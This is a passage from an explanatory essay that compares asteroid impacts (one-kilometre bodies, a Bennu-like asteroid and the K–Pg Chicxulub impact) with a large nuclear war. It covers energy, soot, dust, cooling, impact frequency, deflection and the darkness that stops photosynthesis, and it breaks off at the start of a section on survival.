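Other estimates from the period were similar. Chapman and Morrison's own figure was 1.5 kilometres, and NASA gave a range of one to two. Sagan and Ostro, writing in the 1990s, expected a collision with a 1.5-kilometre asteroid to end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Carl Sagan also co-wrote the 1983 paper on nuclear winter.

Morrison and colleagues cited Turco's work on nuclear winter both for the kind of climate change to expect and for the effect of cooling on harvests, and wrote that only nuclear war would have comparable consequences. The threshold size for a dangerous asteroid is therefore partly based on the assumption that a kilometre-wide impact would be about as bad as a nuclear war. If the nuclear studies overestimated how easily a few degrees of cooling leads to mass starvation, the threshold should be larger.

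### Energy, blast and fire

An asteroid's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. For a sphere of diameter d and density ρ moving at speed v,

E = ½mv² = (π/12)ρd³v²

A rocky asteroid one kilometre wide, with a density of 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre and a speed of 20 kilometres per second, has an energy of 2.8 × 10^20 joules, or 68,000 Mt. *Designing global climate and atmospheric chemistry simulations* (Toon, Bardeen and Garcia, 2016) covers both this case and the ten-kilometre K–Pg asteroid, which had a thousand times as much energy.

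The smaller asteroid would still release about 155 times the total yield of the 4,400-weapon war. The figures in *Don't Forget to Look Up* (Lubin and Cohen, 2022) put its energy at about ten times that of all the world's nuclear weapons combined. An asteroid 190 metres wide would match the war's 440 Mt, and nobody expects an impact of that size to end civilisation.

Much of the difference comes from how the energy is spread. Morrison and colleagues estimate that an explosion of Y megatons devastates about 100 × Y^(2/3) square kilometres. They based this rule on the forest that an exploding asteroid or comet flattened at Tunguska, in Siberia, in 1908. By this rule, a kilometre-wide asteroid would devastate about 170,000 square kilometres and the 4,400 weapons together about 95,000. The asteroid has 155 times the energy but less than twice the blast area, because most of the energy of a single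 huge explosion goes into ground that far less energy would have destroyed.

Attackers also aim warheads at people or at things people have built, while an asteroid lands at random. At the population density Morrison and colleagues used, the blast from a kilometre-wide asteroid striking land would kill about three million people on average, or perhaps five million with today's population. The estimate for direct deaths in the war was 360 million. A strike near Shanghai or Delhi would kill far more people than the average, but most land is thinly populated.

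A kilometre-wide asteroid has too little energy to heat the sky over most of the planet, as debris from the K–Pg impact did. It would ignite only what lay within sight of its fireball, an area that Toon and colleagues estimate at about 41,000 square kilometres, the size of Switzerland. If that area were dense forest, about 920 Tg of carbon might burn. If 3% of that became soot, the fires would produce 28 Tg, less than a fifth of the 150 Tg in the main war simulation. Toon and colleagues expect half of the soot to stay near the ground, where rain would soon remove it.

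Even this amount assumes an unusually sooty fire. Toon and colleagues inferred the 3% from the amount of soot and charcoal in the K–Pg debris layer. It agrees with laboratory and other observations of wood burning under the conditions of very large, intense fires, but it is about 60 times the usual figure for wildfires. At the usual figure, the forest would produce about half a teragram of soot. The uncertainty resembles the one about burning cities, except that here the fuel depends on where the asteroid lands, and a strike on desert, ice or ocean would produce no soot.

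### Strikes on land and at sea

The main danger from a land strike may be rock dust. The impact turns part of the asteroid and the ground beneath it into vapour, which rises about a thousand kilometres and spreads over half the Earth as it falls back. Much of the vapour condenses into droplets that fall quickly. The rest could condense into particles about 20 nanometres across, small enough to stay in the atmosphere for a year or more.

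Toon and colleagues give 1,000 Tg as the upper limit for these nanoparticles, which would produce a global optical depth of about 1.5. The lower limit is zero, since all the vapour might condense onto the larger droplets instead. Forest soot would add only about 0.05 to 0.1. The optical depths for the nanoparticles and the soot both assume that the particles clump together until they are one micrometre in radius. On that assumption, 150 Tg of soot from a war would have an optical depth of only about 0.25. The value is much higher in the war simulations, where the soot stays in finer or more open clumps. The asteroid's dust could thus block more direct sunlight than the war's soot.

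An asteroid of this size would not necessarily cool the planet more than a nuclear war, because rock dust scatters much of the light that soot would absorb. In the simulations in *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* (Dai and Timmermann, 2025), 400 Tg of dust cools the planet by at most 4 °C. The paper cites earlier simulations in which 27 Tg of soot from a war between India and Pakistan had about the same effect, which means soot cools the planet roughly 15 times as much per tonne.

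The threshold of the 1990s depended on a different kind of dust, made of rock that the impact crushes without melting. Toon and colleagues now expect most of this rock to stay in the crater or fall out nearby, leaving about 26 Tg in the stratosphere with an optical depth of 0.04. Their earlier calculation gave an optical depth near 1 for an impact only one and a half times as energetic. Tambora threw out more than ten times as much crushed rock as this asteroid would. The prediction of a winter after a kilometre-wide impact therefore now depends mainly on nanoparticles, which may not form in large numbers, with soot as a second source if the asteroid hits a forest.

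The effects could be severe if the impact put both dust and soot into the atmosphere. Bardeen, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *Climatic Effects of Medium-Sized Asteroid Impacts on Land*, simulated a kilometre-wide strike in which dust stayed in the air for about three years and soot for about ten. Sunlight at the surface fell by up to 70%, global temperature by up to 8.5 °C, rainfall by half and ozone by 55%. The UV Index in the tropics stayed above 20 for several years. The 4,400-weapon war, simulated with a similar model, released far less energy than the asteroid but cooled the planet slightly more, by 9.5 °C, and destroyed 75% of the ozone.

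Most asteroids would hit water, which covers about 70% of the Earth. Toon and colleagues assume that a kilometre-wide body would not reach the floor of the deep ocean, so it would raise no rock dust and start no fires. It would still throw about 43 Tg of water above an altitude of 15 kilometres, along with sea salt containing chlorine and bromine, which can destroy ozone for several years. But Bardeen and colleagues note that earlier simulations of an ocean strike showed little change in temperature or rainfall.

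If the asteroid hits the ocean, the immediate danger is a tsunami. According to the formulas Morrison and colleagues used, a 1,000 Mt explosion in deep water produces a wave that is still five metres high about 1,000 kilometres away, and this distance grows with the square root of the energy. For a kilometre-wide asteroid it would be about 8,000 kilometres, most of the way across an ocean. Such a wave might rise to 100 metres at the shore and run 22 kilometres across a flat coastal plain. It could kill many millions of people and wreck ports on several continents, but inland farms would still be able to feed the survivors.

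"A one-kilometre asteroid" is therefore an even looser benchmark than "a nuclear war". About seven in ten such asteroids would hit the ocean. Forests cover about 7.5% of the Earth's surface, so perhaps one in thirteen would set fire to a large forest. If kilometre-wide asteroids hit Earth about every 600,000 years, the full combination of dust and forest soot would occur about once in eight million years, and only if the nanoparticles form.

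### A strike by an asteroid like Bennu

Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres wide, has a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting Earth in September 2182. Dai and Timmermann simulated the effects of dust from a roughly similar asteroid hitting land. Their model simulates the atmosphere, ocean and plant growth together, and groups dust particles into 21 sizes as they collide and stick to each other. They placed 100, 200, 300 or 400 Tg of dust about 50 kilometres above the Western Hemisphere and simulated four years in each case.

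The planet cooled by at most 1.6 °C with 100 Tg of dust, 2.7 °C with 200, 3.4 °C with 300 and 4.0 °C with 400. Nearly 90% of the dust stayed in the air for almost a year, but less than 10% remained after two years. Sunlight recovered at about the same time, while the cooled ocean kept temperatures below normal for more than four years.

With 400 Tg of dust, rainfall fell by 15% and ozone by 32%. Land plant growth fell by 36% at the worst point and marine plankton growth by 25%. Crop yields were down by about half in late spring and early summer, mainly because of losses in East Asia, but rose in autumn as western Europe produced more. Iron-rich dust also fertilised iron-poor waters in the Southern Ocean and the eastern Pacific, where algae called diatoms bloomed for years. Dai and Timmermann suggest that these blooms could relieve some of the food shortage, though people would have to catch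 whatever fed on the algae.

EarthSky (2025) reported that Bennu would destroy a third of the ozone layer if it hit the Earth. That figure comes from the 400 Tg case, which requires an asteroid 739 metres wide producing the maximum possible dust. An asteroid 465 metres wide could produce at most 100 Tg, and one 500 metres wide, roughly the size of Bennu, about 125 Tg. Bennu's effects would therefore be closer to the mildest of the four cases, in which the Earth cools by less than 2 °C.

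Even these amounts are upper limits, because Dai and Timmermann scaled them down from the 1,000 Tg that Toon and colleagues gave as the maximum for a kilometre-wide impact. But they left out soot and sulfur, which would deepen and prolong the cold. Their model became unstable above 500 Tg, so it cannot yet simulate the full 1,000 Tg.

### How often asteroids strike

To estimate the rate of impacts, astronomers first work out how many asteroids of each size pass near the Earth's orbit, including those they have not seen. Size is hard to judge because a small, pale asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one, so researchers combine visible-light surveys with measurements of heat from an infrared space telescope. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) uses this method to estimate that there are about 830 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide, give or take 60. Each has a chance of just under 0.2% of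 hitting the Earth in a million years. Multiplying the two gives about 1.6 impacts per million years, or one every 570,000 to 660,000 years.

Morbidelli, Delbo and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased albedo distribution for Near Earth Objects*, counted about 1,000 such objects but found an interval of 750,000 years between impacts, because they estimated a lower chance of impact for each object. For the largest bodies, Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, modelled how asteroids drift out of the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, and estimated 16 to 32 impacts per billion years by asteroids over five kilometres wide and two to four by those over ten.

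| Diameter | Energy (Mt) | Average time between impacts (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 m | 68 | about 14,000 | Calculated from the count in *NEOMOD 3* |
| Over 140 m | 190 | 19,000–24,000 | *NEOMOD 3* |
| 300 m to 1 km | 1,800–68,000 | 100,000–200,000 | Timmermann, in EarthSky |
| Over 1 km | 68,000 | 570,000–750,000 | *NEOMOD 3*; Morbidelli and colleagues |
| Over 5 km | 8.5 million | 31–63 million | Nesvorný and colleagues |
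| Over 10 km | 68 million | 250–500 million | Nesvorný and colleagues |

The energies are for a rocky asteroid of the stated diameter moving at 20 kilometres per second. Real asteroids vary in density and speed, so an individual asteroid's energy could be several times higher or lower. The intervals are averages, and a long gap since the last impact doesn't make the next one more likely.

The interval in the last row differs from the 100 million years that Alvarez and colleagues gave in 1980 and that Lubin and Cohen still use. If each ten-kilometre asteroid killed all eight billion people, the expected deaths would be 16 to 32 a year at the newer rate, instead of 80. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one impact in the past 66 million years is between 12% and 23%, so an impact in that time is not very surprising.

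Smaller catastrophes contribute more expected deaths because they are much more frequent. Morrison and colleagues thought that impacts at their threshold occurred about every 500,000 years. If each killed a quarter of today's population, the average would be 4,000 deaths a year. Newer counts lower this to about 600 under the same assumption, because interpolating between the table's rates for one and five kilometres gives an impact by an asteroid over two kilometres wide about every 3.5 million years. The lower average is still at least 18 times the figure for ten-kilometre asteroids.

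### Finding and deflecting asteroids

These rates are long-run averages that don't account for which asteroids astronomers have already found. Asteroids follow predictable orbits, so once astronomers have found one, they can calculate its position for a century or more ahead. At the end of 1992 they had found fewer than 10% of the kilometre-wide asteroids. *The Spaceguard Survey*, which summarised a NASA workshop of 1991–92, proposed a search for the rest and predicted that it would usually give several decades of warning. In 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of all kilometre-wide asteroids. By 2004, astronomers had found well over half, according to *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004).

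More than 95% of near-Earth asteroids this size have now been found, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026). *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 88%. Both percentages are approximate. By November 2015 NASA had listed 878 near-Earth objects of about a kilometre or more, which is above the central estimate in *NEOMOD 3* for how many exist, so some listed objects must be smaller than their brightness suggests.

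None of the known kilometre-wide asteroids is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. If 5% to 12% of asteroids this size are still undiscovered, the yearly chance that one of them will hit is between one in 12 million and one in 5 million, compared with about one in 600,000 before anyone searched. Anyone who uses "the asteroid risk" as a standard of acceptable danger has to choose between these rates, and governments considered the higher one worth reducing, which is why the lower one exists.

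Astronomers have found a much smaller share of the smaller asteroids, about 40% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre wide. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) puts the share at only 26–34% for everything over about 100 metres. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) forecasts that the new Rubin Observatory's survey in Chile will detect about 72% of near-Earth objects over 140 metres. According to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), the undiscovered objects are probably on much the same kinds of orbit as the known ones, except possibly those from other star systems.

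Early warning makes deflection much easier. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second shifts it by about 6,300 kilometres over 20 years, roughly the radius of the Earth. With 75 days left, the same shift requires a change of one metre per second. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, and cut the time it takes to orbit its larger companion by about half an hour. A kilometre-wide asteroid has roughly 300 times the volume, so deflecting it would take a much heavier spacecraft, many spacecraft or a great deal of time.

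If there were too little time for that, engineers might try to break the asteroid up. Lubin and Cohen calculate that it would take about 4 kilotons of energy to scatter the pieces of a kilometre-wide asteroid at five metres per second, fast enough for them to miss the Earth a month later. They estimate from an underground nuclear test that only 2.3% of a bomb's yield would go into moving the rock, so breaking it up would take about 180 kilotons, less than the yield of two of the 100-kiloton warheads in the war scenario. The bombs would have to explode inside the asteroid, and existing high-yield designs would probably not survive the collision.

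Comets are harder to guard against than asteroids. Long-period comets come from far beyond the planets and may never have passed the Earth in recorded history, so no catalogue lists them in advance. Some arrive at more than 50 kilometres per second, with over six times the energy per tonne of an asteroid moving at 20 kilometres per second. Morrison and colleagues put their impact rate at less than a quarter of the asteroid rate for the same energy. That was a minor share in 1993, but astronomers have since found most large asteroids, so comets may now account for as much of the remaining danger as undiscovered asteroids. In simulations for *The Spaceguard Survey*, a search covering part of the sky each month spotted only 35% of Earth-crossing long-period comets over a kilometre wide at least three months ahead. Searching the whole dark sky raised this to 77%. Lubin and Cohen argue that nuclear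 devices could break up even a ten-kilometre comet with six months' warning, but nobody has built or tested such a system.

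## The ten-kilometre asteroid of 66 million years ago

The asteroid that struck what is now the Yucatán Peninsula released about a thousand times as much energy as a one-kilometre asteroid would. It is the only impact that geologists have convincingly linked to a mass extinction, according to *Earth's Impact Events Through Geologic Time*, a review of the ages of craters and debris layers. Researchers still disagree about which of the materials the impact threw into the air caused most of the deaths.

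### The first hours

The asteroid hit a shallow sea at an angle and left a crater about 200 kilometres wide. *The Chicxulub impact and its environmental consequences* (Morgan, Bralower and colleagues, 2022) describes how the impact threw out rock in a plume above the site and a curtain of debris around it. The most heavily shocked rock left at more than 11 kilometres per second, roughly the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Several thousand gigatonnes of rock (a gigatonne is 1,000 Tg) left at more than five kilometres per second, compared with the asteroid's own mass of about 1,400 gigatonnes.

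The impact caused an earthquake of roughly magnitude 10.5. The largest earthquake instruments have recorded, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of about 9.5 and released around a thirtieth of the energy. Tsunamis left deposits around the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. At Tanis in North Dakota, about 3,000 kilometres from the crater, the shaking set off surges of water, according to *Seasonal calibration of the end-cretaceous Chicxulub impact event*. The ear bones of fish that died in the first hours after the impact show that it was spring in the Northern Hemisphere. But the earthquake and waves were too brief and too local to change life across the planet, as Eos' *A Post-Impact Deep Freeze for Dinosaurs* points out.

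The vapour spread much further. It rose thousands of kilometres and condensed into droplets of rock about a quarter of a millimetre across, which fell back over the whole Earth. Around 20,000 of them landed on every square centimetre of ground. More than 4,000 kilometres from the crater, the debris layer is usually only a few millimetres thick.

Even a layer that thin brought a lot of heat. About 4.4 kilograms of spherules fell on each square metre, and at five kilometres per second that mass carries 55 million joules, as much energy as 15 hours of overhead sunlight. Friction with the air turned nearly all of this into heat some 70 kilometres up, and about half of the heat would have radiated downward. If most of the debris arrived within two hours, the heat reaching the ground was roughly four times as intense as midday sunlight throughout, and more if the debris was moving faster.

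*Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, describes this pulse as strong enough to kill exposed animals and ignite vegetation. Claire Belcher and colleagues, however, argued in a series of papers that there were no global fires. A group that included Toon later examined each of their arguments and concluded that there were. Other researchers inferred from carbon isotopes in ocean sediment that at least a quarter of the vegetation above ground had burned.

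### Soot, dust and sulfur in the upper atmosphere

The best evidence for large fires is the soot that Wendy Wolbach and colleagues found in the debris layer at sites from Denmark to New Zealand. From 11 sites they estimated a worldwide total of about 56,000 Tg of carbon, give or take 15,000 Tg. About 27% of this, or 15,000 Tg, was fine soot, and most of the rest was charcoal. The soot lies in the same thin band as the iridium from the asteroid, so both must have fallen within a few years of the impact.

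Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, argued for a much smaller amount of soot, between 500 and 2,600 Tg, and a different source, the oil-rich rock beneath the crater. They measured only certain hydrocarbons that make up a tiny part of soot, at one site in Spain and one in Haiti, and multiplied the results by between 17,000 and 86,000 to get a total. Toon and colleagues object that the Kaiho group gave little or no support for these factors, whereas Wolbach measured the carbon directly. That seems a strong reason to prefer the larger figure.

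The soot may have come from more than one source. *Organic matter from the Chicxulub crater exacerbated the K–Pg impact winter* (2020) presents evidence that some of the burnt material came from the rock the asteroid hit, but several groups have calculated that this rock held too little carbon to account for all of Wolbach's soot. The amount of soot matters more for the climate than its source, but the source affects how the impact can be used as a benchmark. If the extinction required a hit on oil-rich rock, most asteroids of this size would do much less harm, and disasters like this one would be rarer than ten-kilometre impacts.

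Toon and colleagues also estimated the optical depth of the other materials, assuming that they all clumped into particles one micrometre in radius. Their estimates are about 90 for the finest crushed rock, about 450 for sulfate and as much as 2,000 for iron-rich particles from the vaporised rock. Fine soot and charcoal together have an optical depth of about 100.

Soot may have mattered more than these figures suggest. Nobody has measured the mass of the iron-rich particles, and the lower limit is zero. The sulfur, about half from the asteroid and half from the rocks of Yucatán, probably reacted on the surfaces of the other particles and fell out with them. Sulfate also scatters sunlight, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground, whereas soot absorbs it.

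### Simulations of the impact winter

Early simulations concentrated on dust. In 1994 Covey and colleagues added a large amount of it to a coarse model of the atmosphere. According to *Climate Modelling of Mass-Extinction Events* (2009), the continents cooled by about 13 °C for a few days but were only 6 °C below normal by the end of the first year. Rainfall dropped by more than 90% for several months. In this simulation, the impact winter was milder on land than the winter in recent simulations of the 4,400-weapon war.

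#### Soot

Charles Bardeen and colleagues at NCAR published a far more severe result in 2017. They put 15,000 Tg of soot into a version of the model that Coupe's group later used for nuclear war. CU Boulder's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid could have thrust Earth into 2 years of darkness* quotes Toon, a co-author of the study, as saying that the world was at first "about as dark as a moonlit night". In the simulation, sunlight at the surface stayed below 1% of normal for almost two years. The land cooled by up to 28 °C and the oceans by up to 11 °C. Since oceans cover 71% of the Earth, this works out to an average global cooling of about 16 °C. Middle latitudes stayed below freezing for three or four years, but the oceans, the coasts and parts of the tropics did not freeze.

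The soot heated the stratosphere by more than 200 °C, and the hot air held a great deal of water vapour. As the soot slowly thinned, the air cooled and some of the vapour turned to ice, which carried down more soot and cooled the air further. This feedback removed the remaining soot within a few months, after it had lingered for years. By then the heat and water had destroyed much of the ozone layer, so strong ultraviolet light reached the surface when the darkness ended.

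Bardeen and colleagues used the present-day arrangement of continents and left out sulfur. They also had to modify the model as they went, because it was not designed for such extreme temperatures.

#### Sulfur

Brugger and colleagues (2017), in *Baby, it's cold outside*, simulated sulfate instead and found a colder climate. The global average temperature fell by at least 26 °C and stayed below freezing for 3 to 16 years, depending on how long the sulfate remained in the stratosphere. Recovery took more than 30 years. The cooling also mixed the oceans, which could have brought nutrients to the surface and caused a plankton bloom once there was enough light.

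A later measurement counts against sulfur as the main cause. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (2025) estimates that the impact released 67 ± 39 gigatonnes of sulfur, based on rocks from the crater and from debris sites elsewhere. That is about a fifth of what earlier computer simulations of the impact suggested, though close to the 90 gigatonnes that Toon and colleagues used. Less sulfur should mean a milder winter, but not in proportion. Simulations of volcanic eruptions suggest that thicker sulfate clouds form larger particles, which fall out sooner.

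The effect of an impact also depends on the climate beforehand. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* describes simulations of an impact that released 200 gigatonnes of sulfur dioxide (100 gigatonnes of sulfur). The simulated Earth froze over completely when it started with the climate of the last ice age, but not when it started with the preindustrial climate or the warmer climate of the Cretaceous.

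#### Soot, sulfur and dust compared

In *Causes and Climatic Consequences of the Impact Winter at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (2020), Tabor, Bardeen and colleagues simulated the effects of soot, sulfur and dust in one model. Each sharply reduced temperature and rainfall, but only soot kept light too low for photosynthesis for many months. Dust fell out too soon, and sulfur let too much light through. Tabor concluded that darkness, rather than cold, probably explains much of the extinction. Manoj Joshi, a climate scientist who was not involved, remarked in *Darkness, not cold, likely responsible for dinosaur-killing extinction* (2020) that soot in this model cut sunlight far more than the other particles did, but did not cool the surface much more.

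In *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust*, Senel, Kaskes and colleagues (2023) then made a new case for dust. The grains they measured in the boundary sediment were 0.8 to 8 micrometres across. In their simulations, dust this fine could stay in the atmosphere for 15 years, cool the planet by up to 15 °C and stop photosynthesis for at least a year.

Tabor and Senel disagree mainly about how long the dust stays up, which depends on grain size. Senel's group had the advantage of measured grain sizes. But Toon and colleagues expect particles larger than a micrometre to fall fairly quickly, and most of Senel's size range is above that, so the 15-year estimate may apply only to the finest dust. Tabor's result should not count as independent confirmation of Bardeen's, because Bardeen, Garcia and Toon worked on both papers.

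### What geologists can and cannot tell from the rocks

Geologists largely agree that the asteroid caused the extinction. The main rival explanation was the huge volcanic eruptions in India that formed the Deccan Traps. *On impact and volcanism across the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (2020) combines temperature records with models of the carbon cycle and concludes that a major release of volcanic gas began and ended well before the impact, and that only the impact coincided with the extinction. *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event* describes a temperature drop of 2 to 5 °C, probably caused by volcanic sulfur, about 30,000 years before the impact. The climate had recovered before the asteroid struck.

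That cooling lasted less than 10,000 years, and researchers had doubted they could detect anything so short in the rocks. The impact winter was at least a few hundred times shorter. In most places its whole record is a few millimetres of clay, in which nobody can tell the second year from the twelfth. Morgan and colleagues therefore consider it unsettled whether the winter lasted for many months or for more than a decade. They hope to narrow the range by studying places where sediment built up faster.

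Geologists can measure how much soot and sulfur the layer contains, but not how the particles behaved in the air. Soot may have drifted as open chains or compact balls, which block very different amounts of light, and any loose clumps have since broken up. Wolbach's team also used ultrasound to break up clumps in the samples before measuring the particles. As of 2016, nobody had directly measured the finest crushed rock.

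Researchers have also tried, with mixed success, to infer conditions after the impact from which species died. Tabor's group thinks widespread fires may have been needed to produce the pattern of extinctions at sea. Kaiho's group explains the extinctions by cold at middle and high latitudes and drought closer to the equator, with enough light left for photosynthesis. Both explanations fit the broad facts that dinosaurs died and many small animals survived, so choosing between them depends on where particular groups lived and what they ate.

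### What died, what lived and how life recovered

About 75% of known species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. Vegetation disappeared almost everywhere for a time. Many large land animals may have died from the heat on the first day. In the sea, the darkness stopped the growth of phytoplankton, the tiny floating organisms at the bottom of the food chain, and whatever ate them starved.

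Animals that could burrow or shelter under water had a better chance of surviving the heat. The coasts of the Arctic and Antarctic may have been refuges in the following months, because the sea there cooled less and species there already coped with long dark winters. Land plants could survive as seeds and spores in the soil until light returned.

The figure of 75% counts species rather than individuals. A species that lost 99.9% of its members but later recovered is among the 25% that survived. The share of individual organisms that died was therefore much higher than the extinction rate, and neither a person's chance of survival nor humanity's can be inferred from that rate.

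The atmosphere cleared within years or decades, but ecosystems took far longer to recover. In 2018, Christopher Lowery and others reported, from cores taken from the crater, that life had returned there within years and that the water above it supported a productive ecosystem within about 30,000 years. Recovery was slower in many other places. *Rapid ocean acidification and protracted Earth system recovery* (2019) uses boron isotopes to show that the impact quickly made the oceans more acidic. The collapse of ocean life then disturbed the global carbon cycle for a long time. Palaeontologists usually estimate that the number of marine species took several million years to recover.

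These recovery times measure how long new species took to replace the lost ones. They are a poor guide to how soon survivors could find food or plant a crop, which depends more on when light and warmth return.

### The three catastrophes side by side

The table below uses Coupe's simulation for the war and Bardeen's 2015 simulation of a severe land strike for the one-kilometre asteroid. For the ten-kilometre asteroid, it takes the darkness from Bardeen's 2017 simulation and the range of cooling from the soot, dust and sulfate models.

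| | War with 4,400 weapons | One-kilometre asteroid on land | Ten-kilometre asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 440 Mt | 68,000 Mt | 68 million Mt |
| Soot and dust | 150 Tg of soot | Up to 28 Tg of soot and 1,000 Tg of very fine dust | 15,000–56,000 Tg of soot, plus dust and sulfur |
| Sunlight at the surface | 30–40% of normal for six months | As low as 30% of normal | Below 1% of normal for almost two years |
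| Peak global cooling | 9.5 °C | Up to 8.5 °C | 15 °C to more than 26 °C |
| Duration | Light returns to normal in about 10 years, temperature in up to 15 | Dust lasts about 3 years, soot about 10 | Soot lasts about 6 years; temperature takes over 30 to recover in the sulfate model |
| Average interval | No basis for an estimate | 570,000–750,000 years | 250–500 million years |

The figures in the first two columns depend on uncertain amounts of soot or dust. The ten-kilometre asteroid is worse than either of the other disasters, but how much worse varies greatly from row to row. It released about 150,000 times as much energy as the war and 100 times as much soot (counting only fine soot), yet its peak cooling was only about two to three times as great.

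### Why such different energies produce such similar cooling

The war produces about a third of a teragram (Tg) of soot per megaton. The asteroid produced about 0.0002 Tg per megaton, some 1,500 times less, partly because most of its energy went into rock and water rather than fires. The supply of fuel also limited the soot. If Wolbach's figures are right, most of the vegetation on land burned, so an asteroid with twice the energy could not have burned twice as much.

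An impact's energy alone is a poor guide to its effects. About 35 million years ago, another large asteroid made the Popigai crater in Siberia, but no mass extinction followed. Toon and colleagues put its energy at about 12% of the K–Pg asteroid's, or 8 million Mt, which is more than 18,000 times the yield of the 4,400-weapon war. Lowery, Morgan and colleagues (2019) found in *Ocean drilling perspectives on meteorite impacts* that marine sediments show no significant environmental change from any impact except the one at the end of the Cretaceous. A few years of cold could easily leave no trace in such sediments, so an impact like Popigai might still be terrible for a species that depends on farming.

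The next step is from soot to light. Spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^18 square centimetres, 15,000 Tg of soot comes to 0.00294 grams above each one. Soot has a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre. For particles with a radius of one micrometre, or 0.0001 centimetres, and an extinction efficiency of 2, the formula for optical depth gives

τ = (3 × 0.00294 × 2) / (4 × 1.8 × 0.0001) = 24.5

The same calculation for the war's 150 Tg gives an optical depth of 0.245. This is a hundredth of the asteroid's 24.5, the same ratio as the masses, but the light that gets through falls exponentially with optical depth. About 78% of a direct beam gets through at 0.245, compared with about one part in 40 billion at 24.5.

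Particle shape can change these values a great deal. In Coupe and colleagues' simulation, the soot forms open clumps, which raise the war's optical depth to 2.8. The asteroid's soot would also block more light if it formed open clumps. However, particles in a thicker cloud collide more often and grow larger, which reduces the light each gram blocks.

The war removes 60–70% of the sunlight at the surface in the first six months, after accounting for scattered light, so even total darkness would remove only another 30–40%. The asteroid therefore blocked only about one and a half times as much sunlight as the war does, which is the main reason that a hundred times as much soot causes far less than a hundred times the cooling.

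Heat from the oceans and from the soot layer also limited the cold. The oceans hold a lot of heat and release it slowly, and the soot fell out before they had lost most of it. The soot layer radiated heat downward. Coupe and colleagues note that in the asteroid simulation, the hot stratosphere increased the infrared radiation that reached the ground, whereas in the war simulation this radiation decreased because the lower atmosphere had cooled. Sulfate reflects sunlight and absorbs little of it, so it produces less of this warming, which may be one reason Brugger's sulfate winter is colder than Bardeen's soot winter.

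In some simulations, the cooling levels off as the soot increases. *Abrupt Climate Change Caused by Global Fires from a Large Meteor Impact* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2015) used 70,000 Tg of soot, nearly five times the amount used later, and the land still cooled by 28 °C and the oceans by 11 °C. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, which builds on the work of Kaiho's group, gives a global cooling of 2–3 °C for 200 Tg, 4–6 °C for 500 Tg, 8–10 °C for 1,500 Tg and 8–11 °C for 2,600 Tg.

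Those smaller numbers are also a reason for caution about the comparison with nuclear war. In that model 200 Tg of soot cools the planet by 2–3 °C, while in Coupe's model 150 Tg cools it by 9.5 °C. Some of the difference may come from how much soot each model puts low enough for rain to remove. If the milder result were right for a war, the asteroid's peak cooling would be perhaps five to ten times the war's, which is still far less than the ratio of their soot masses.

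Other effects increase even less with the extra soot. In the 70,000 Tg simulation, the ozone layer lost 80% of its ozone, compared with 75% after the war. The UV Index in the tropics later rose above 40, compared with 35, and global rainfall fell by 80%, compared with 58%. The asteroid's soot cleared sooner, after about six years, because so much water had entered the stratosphere. A little of the war's soot remained for a decade.

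### Darkness that stops photosynthesis

The K–Pg impact cooled the Earth somewhat more than a nuclear war would, but it blocked far more sunlight. Light falls to 30–40% of normal in the first months after the war, compared with less than 1% after the asteroid.

Plants with a third of their normal light can still grow if they are warm and wet enough, so farmers in the warmest countries might harvest something after the nuclear war. Below about 1% of normal light, photosynthesis supplies a plant with less energy than it uses. Changing crops or farming elsewhere would not help, because the darkness would cover the tropics and the oceans as well. People would have to live on stored food, animals and plants that were already alive, and whatever food they could make without sunlight.

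After the war, light falls close to this limit only near the poles, where some places receive less than 5% of their normal light in the first summer. A cloud with an optical depth of 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) cuts a direct beam to 1%, but cutting total light to 1% takes a greater optical depth.

The soot simulations roughly indicate how much more smoke a war would need to produce to stop photosynthesis. In Bardeen's simulations, 5,000 Tg made photosynthesis impossible for a year. In those by Kaiho's group, 2,600 Tg did not stop it on land or at the sea surface. If the two models are comparable, the threshold is between these amounts, at 17 to 33 times the 150 Tg of the war scenario. The models differ on cooling, so the true threshold could be outside that range, but it would have to be very far below it for a war on this scale to stop photosynthesis.

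Pale particles are less effective at causing darkness. Gerstl and Zardecki's *Reduction of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Under Extreme Stratospheric-Aerosol Loads* calculated that reducing photosynthesis to a thousandth of normal would take 10,000 to 40,000 Tg of particles in the stratosphere. That is at least ten times the upper limit for the very fine dust from a one-kilometre asteroid.

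## Who would survive, and whether civilisation would recover

Two years without photosynthesis would kill most people, but a few might live on stored food until the light came back. Civilisation would recover only if some people survived, enough of them found each other to raise new generations, and their descendants rebuilt industry. Researchers can use climate and crop models to estimate how many people could eat. They know much less about rebuilding, because industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide. The historical evidence is all indirect, drawn from the fall of individual states and empires, and from plagues and volcanic winters that struck societies made up mostly of farmers.

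### How many survivors it takes

In an essay on whether collapse would lead to extinction, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez started from the number of people each catastrophe would leave alive, setting aside how likely it was. She defined collapse as the failure of almost all the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems at once for more than six months, and asked whether the survivors would die out within about a generation.

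| Deaths | People left alive | Other damage | Example | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
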